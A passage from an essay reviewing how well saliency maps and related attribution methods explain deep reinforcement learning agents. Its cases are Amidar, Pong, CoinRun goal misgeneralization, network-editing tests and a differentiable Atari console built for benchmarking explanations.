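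Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency leaves the agent's behaviour underdetermined. That seems right, but the experiment also supports the maps in one respect. Changing nothing except the score made the agent play differently, so the agent does use the score, and the maps had highlighted it. (For Beylier and colleagues' Breakout agents, both the maps and the tests suggested that the score hardly mattered.)

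A faithful map also need not change whenever the behaviour does. Suppose an agent turns right when 0.1 × score − 5 is positive and left when it is negative. At a score of 40 the formula gives −1, so the agent turns left, and at 60 it gives 1, so the agent turns right. The derivative is 0.1 in both cases, so the gradient map is the same both times, and correct both times. The map cannot show whether the agent uses the score as a place marker or as a sign of coming reward, or how badly it will play when the score is wrong.

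### Enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues watched videos and had the impression that enemies became brighter as they approached the player, which might happen if the agent had learned to avoid them. They recorded the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer or further away and measured the brightness again.

They report no meaningful correlation, but their figures are mixed. In the object maps, one enemy got brighter as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275. For another, the paper prints a correlation of −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35, which are inconsistent, and −0.03 was probably meant. In the blur maps, all five enemies showed a modest correlation in the expected direction, from −0.19 to −0.32.

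Moving the enemies removed most of this effect. The object-map correlations were then all within 0.07 of zero, and in the blur maps only one enemy still showed a detectable correlation, at −0.126. Something other than nearness therefore mostly explains why near enemies are somewhat brighter in ordinary play. Perhaps the player and enemies tend to meet in parts of the board where the network is more sensitive to everything. The Jacobian results for moved enemies are unusable because the table lists zeros throughout, even for the p-values.

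Here, too, the saliency map could be accurate even if the explanation drawn from it is wrong. An agent that has memorised a safe route through a deterministic game does not need to watch its enemies, so a faithful map would show no effect of their distance. Putting an enemy in the agent's path and seeing whether the agent turns would show more directly than any map whether it responds to enemies.

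These three cases are thin evidence. They cover only one agent for each of two games, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary because they were mainly proposing a method. The survey supports their advice to treat the maps as exploratory at least as well as the experiments do, because it shows how rarely anyone had checked. Saulières still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues' paper for a detailed analysis of how people use the maps with agents.

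### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a Pong agent whose saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. When they made the opponent invisible, the agent could no longer catch the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, and the agent had learned to rely on that paddle's height as a guide to the ball's.

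The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did matter to the agent. But a viewer would assume that the agent was watching its opponent for the usual reasons. As Delfosse and colleagues say, such maps show that an element is important without showing why. They were able to fix the problem in a different type of agent, which extracts a list of objects and relations from the screen and uses that list to decide what to do. When they removed the opponent's position from the list, the agent based its play on the ball.

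In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a variant that keeps the opponent visible. They overwrite one value in the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. The ball and the agent's paddle behave as usual, and the agent's task is no harder. This is close to an ideal test of whether the agent uses a feature, because only that feature changes.

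They built over 224 variants of 33 games in this way, most of them meant to make the game easier. In one variant of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars have stopped. On 15 selected variants, people did better than on the original game in 13 cases, while the agents' performance mostly collapsed. Even the best of the standard deep agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

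A collapse like that shows that an agent depended on something the variant removed, but it doesn't always show what. A network trained only on moving cars may fail with parked ones for several reasons. A saliency map could suggest which feature to vary next, and varying one feature at a time would narrow down the cause.

Such tests can also cover far more states than the few Breakout screens did. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) took one early and one late observation from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only the 12 inventory entries between them, leaving health, terrain and nearby creatures unchanged. The predicted pattern in the agent's value estimates held for 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs, and a success rate like this 89% makes an explanation much easier to argue about than a picture does.

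### Editing the network instead of the game

Hilton and colleagues took another approach in 2020, with an agent that plays CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, to reach a coin at the right-hand end. A program generates new levels at random, so the agent can't memorise them. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

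They applied integrated gradients to the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, rather than to the pixels, with a baseline of zero. They then sorted the layer's feature maps into a few groups and named each group by looking at the screens that activated it most. One group responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left. This partly supplies the missing concept, since the reader sees the label "buzzsaw" and not just a bright patch.

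To check the names, they edited the network. Write A for the layer's activations and v for the direction that stands for buzzsaws. They changed the next layer's weights so that it receives

A − v (v·A) / ‖v‖²

which is A with its buzzsaw component removed. If the name is right, the edited agent should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, by cause.

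| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Each edit mainly had the effect expected from its name. Enemies can turn round, which may account for the 0.97. Other kinds of failure barely changed, though they should have risen too if the edits had disrupted the network in the way an unnatural input, such as a blurred screen, might. This result supports an explanation more strongly than anything in the Breakout or Amidar experiments, because the explanation correctly predicted a specific change in behaviour.

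The explanation was still incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the buzzsaw direction had only about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must also detect them in other ways. The other convolutional layers were much harder to interpret.

They suspect that the method worked because the levels vary. For networks trained on 100,000 levels, two researchers judged between 70% and 96% of the features interpretable, compared with 4% to 53% for networks trained on 100 levels. These judgements were subjective and not fully blind. But their suspicion, if correct, would help explain the Breakout result, because every game of Breakout starts with the same wall, and an agent can do well without a general notion of a tunnel.

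### The coin that the agent ignores

In CoinRun's normal levels, the coin is always next to a wall at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then placed the coin at random (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, though some picked it up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and that even this small difference may come from better survival skills.

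More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

The researchers also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it too ignored the moved coin. In ordinary levels, however, the attributions for that agent had marked the coin as positive. Someone looking at them could easily have concluded that the agent had learned to pursue the coin.

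Part of the explanation is that the pictures described the critic, while the actor selects the agent's moves. Suppose the critic computes coin + wall, where each term is 1 if that object is visible and 0 otherwise, while the actor moves right unless something is in the way. A faithful map of the critic would highlight the coin, even though the coin has no influence on where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues found a similar split in their own agent. Its critic assigned high value to the wall at the end of the level, but its actor headed right and went through the wall when it could.

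A map of the actor would have been more relevant, but it wouldn't show a habit of moving right, because that habit doesn't have to depend on any pixel. Maps show what would change an action, so a map of this actor would highlight the obstacles that make it jump.

Another problem is that the coin and the wall always appear together in training. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and make the same predictions in training. In the second case, a faithful map would give the wall a negative score. They did see scores with unexpected signs. Langosco and colleagues did too, and looked only at the size of the scores in their own gradient maps. The end wall had large scores in those maps,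 and occasionally the coin did as well. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the maps alone couldn't rule out some role for the coin. Comparing the critic's estimates directly showed more clearly that the coin made no discernible difference to them.

When the researchers applied Hilton's hidden-layer method to levels with a moved coin, the coin mostly lost its positive score. Hilton warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The agent had trained on an older version of the game, which draws the player's speed in a corner of the screen, so the new levels differed from its training in more than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the new levels to choose which directions in the layer to display, so a weakened coin direction might not have been selected. Even if the coin's score did drop, the early layers may no longer detect a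 coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may give it less weight. The difference matters for identifying the agent's goal, because an agent that fails to detect a coin might still pursue one that it did detect.

Changing the game can reveal some of an agent's reasons for acting without a saliency map. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes, roughly, that an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Placing the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent effectively guarantees that it gets the coin, yet it still goes on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for going there. If an agent stopped going to the end once it had the coin, getting the coin would count as its reason under this test.

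A map might have raised suspicions about the agent's goal before anyone moved the coin, since the wall was bright and finding a wall was not the task. But the hypotheses "go right", "go to the wall" and "get the coin" all fit the training levels, and they predict different behaviour only when the coin or the wall is somewhere else. A map of a training level describes how the output responds to small changes to that level. Using it to predict what the agent will do when the coin is elsewhere means assuming that the network responds in the same way in both places, and the Breakout experiment suggests that this is a poor assumption.

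### A console whose mechanism is known

In all these studies, nobody knew independently what the agent's network was computing. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) want to test explanation methods on the Atari console itself, because it is complicated but completely understood. They took the idea from Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to the type of processor the console uses. Those methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip is organised.

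Maier and colleagues wrote two new versions of the console in software. On all 64 games they tried, both versions matched an established emulator in every byte of working memory and every pixel of every frame.

The hard part was making the console differentiable, because a processor works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, whose derivatives are zero or undefined. Their solution pairs each exact step with a smooth approximation:

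output = soft + constant(hard − soft)

Here "constant" tells the program to treat the bracket as a fixed number when it computes derivatives. The output is soft + hard − soft, which equals the exact result, but its derivative is that of the smooth version. So the game runs exactly as it should, but the gradients are substitutes for the machine's true derivatives, as Maier and colleagues point out.

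They demonstrated this on Space Invaders by asking how the joystick affects the screen. The joystick moves the player's cannon, whose position the console stores as a whole number of columns. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and a map made from it would show the joystick having no effect. With a smooth substitute for the column number, the derivative for pushing right was entirely on the cannon. The method also worked backwards to find which push is needed to move the cannon right. Pushing right scored +35.7, left scored −35.7, and up and down scored 0.

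This example illustrates well how wrong a correctly computed gradient can be. It is weaker evidence that gradients can be made trustworthy, because Maier and colleagues knew where the whole number was and what to replace it with, which someone explaining an unfamiliar network would not know.

Researchers can now use the console to score an attribution method against the truth, for example by checking which bytes of a game's program or memory produced a given pixel. The console may also help explain agents. If someone connected an agent's network to it, the chain rule would give the derivative of the agent's output with respect to the ball's stored position, not just the pixels that depict it. Such a map would at least be about the same things people mention in their explanations. One of the console's two versions runs about 3 million steps a second on a single graphics card, so running large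 numbers of altered games would be practical.

Maier and colleagues have not yet compared attribution methods on the console or studied a trained agent. Connecting one to the console would not solve the main problem, because only the console's wiring is known. A useful intermediate step would be to write a player by hand, such as a Pong program that follows the opponent's paddle and ignores the ball, and then check which methods highlight the paddle but not the ball.
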